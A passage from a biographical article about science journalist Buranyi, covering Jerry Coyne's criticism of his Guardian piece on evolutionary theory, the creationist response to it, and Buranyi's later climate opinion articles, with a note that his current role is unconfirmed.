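Coyne was angrier, calling the article "a train wreck" in *New video attacks the Guardian's claim that evolutionary biology is obsolete* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022). He had predicted that creationists would use the article, and within weeks Breakpoint, a Christian commentary programme, did. *Which Theory of Evolution?* (Filings, 2022) quotes Breakpoint's claim that it "signals just how urgent the problem has become" for evolutionary theory. Neither side of the Nature debate doubts that evolution happened or that natural selection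 is part of the explanation, though a reader who stopped after Buranyi's opening could easily have missed that.

The argument continued without Buranyi. In *Nature screws up again*, a post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne attacked a favourable review of *Evolution Evolving*, a book by Kevin Lala (formerly Laland) and four colleagues.

### Later work and present role

Buranyi has also written opinion articles for the Guardian. The Daily Climate, an environmental news site, lists two without dates. In one, Buranyi argues that a citizens' assembly on climate change is pointless if the government won't listen to it. In the other, Buranyi warns that rising temperatures will bring more ticks to Britain. Its headline begins "Take it from a Canadian", which is the only indication of Buranyi's nationality in these sources.

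Buranyi's latest firmly dated article is the long Sars post of 5 July 2022, although the one on ticks may be more recent. His present role is unconfirmed. Coyne called him "a Guardian science writer" in 2022, but that could describe anyone with a science article in the paper and does not establish whether Buranyi was still an editor there.
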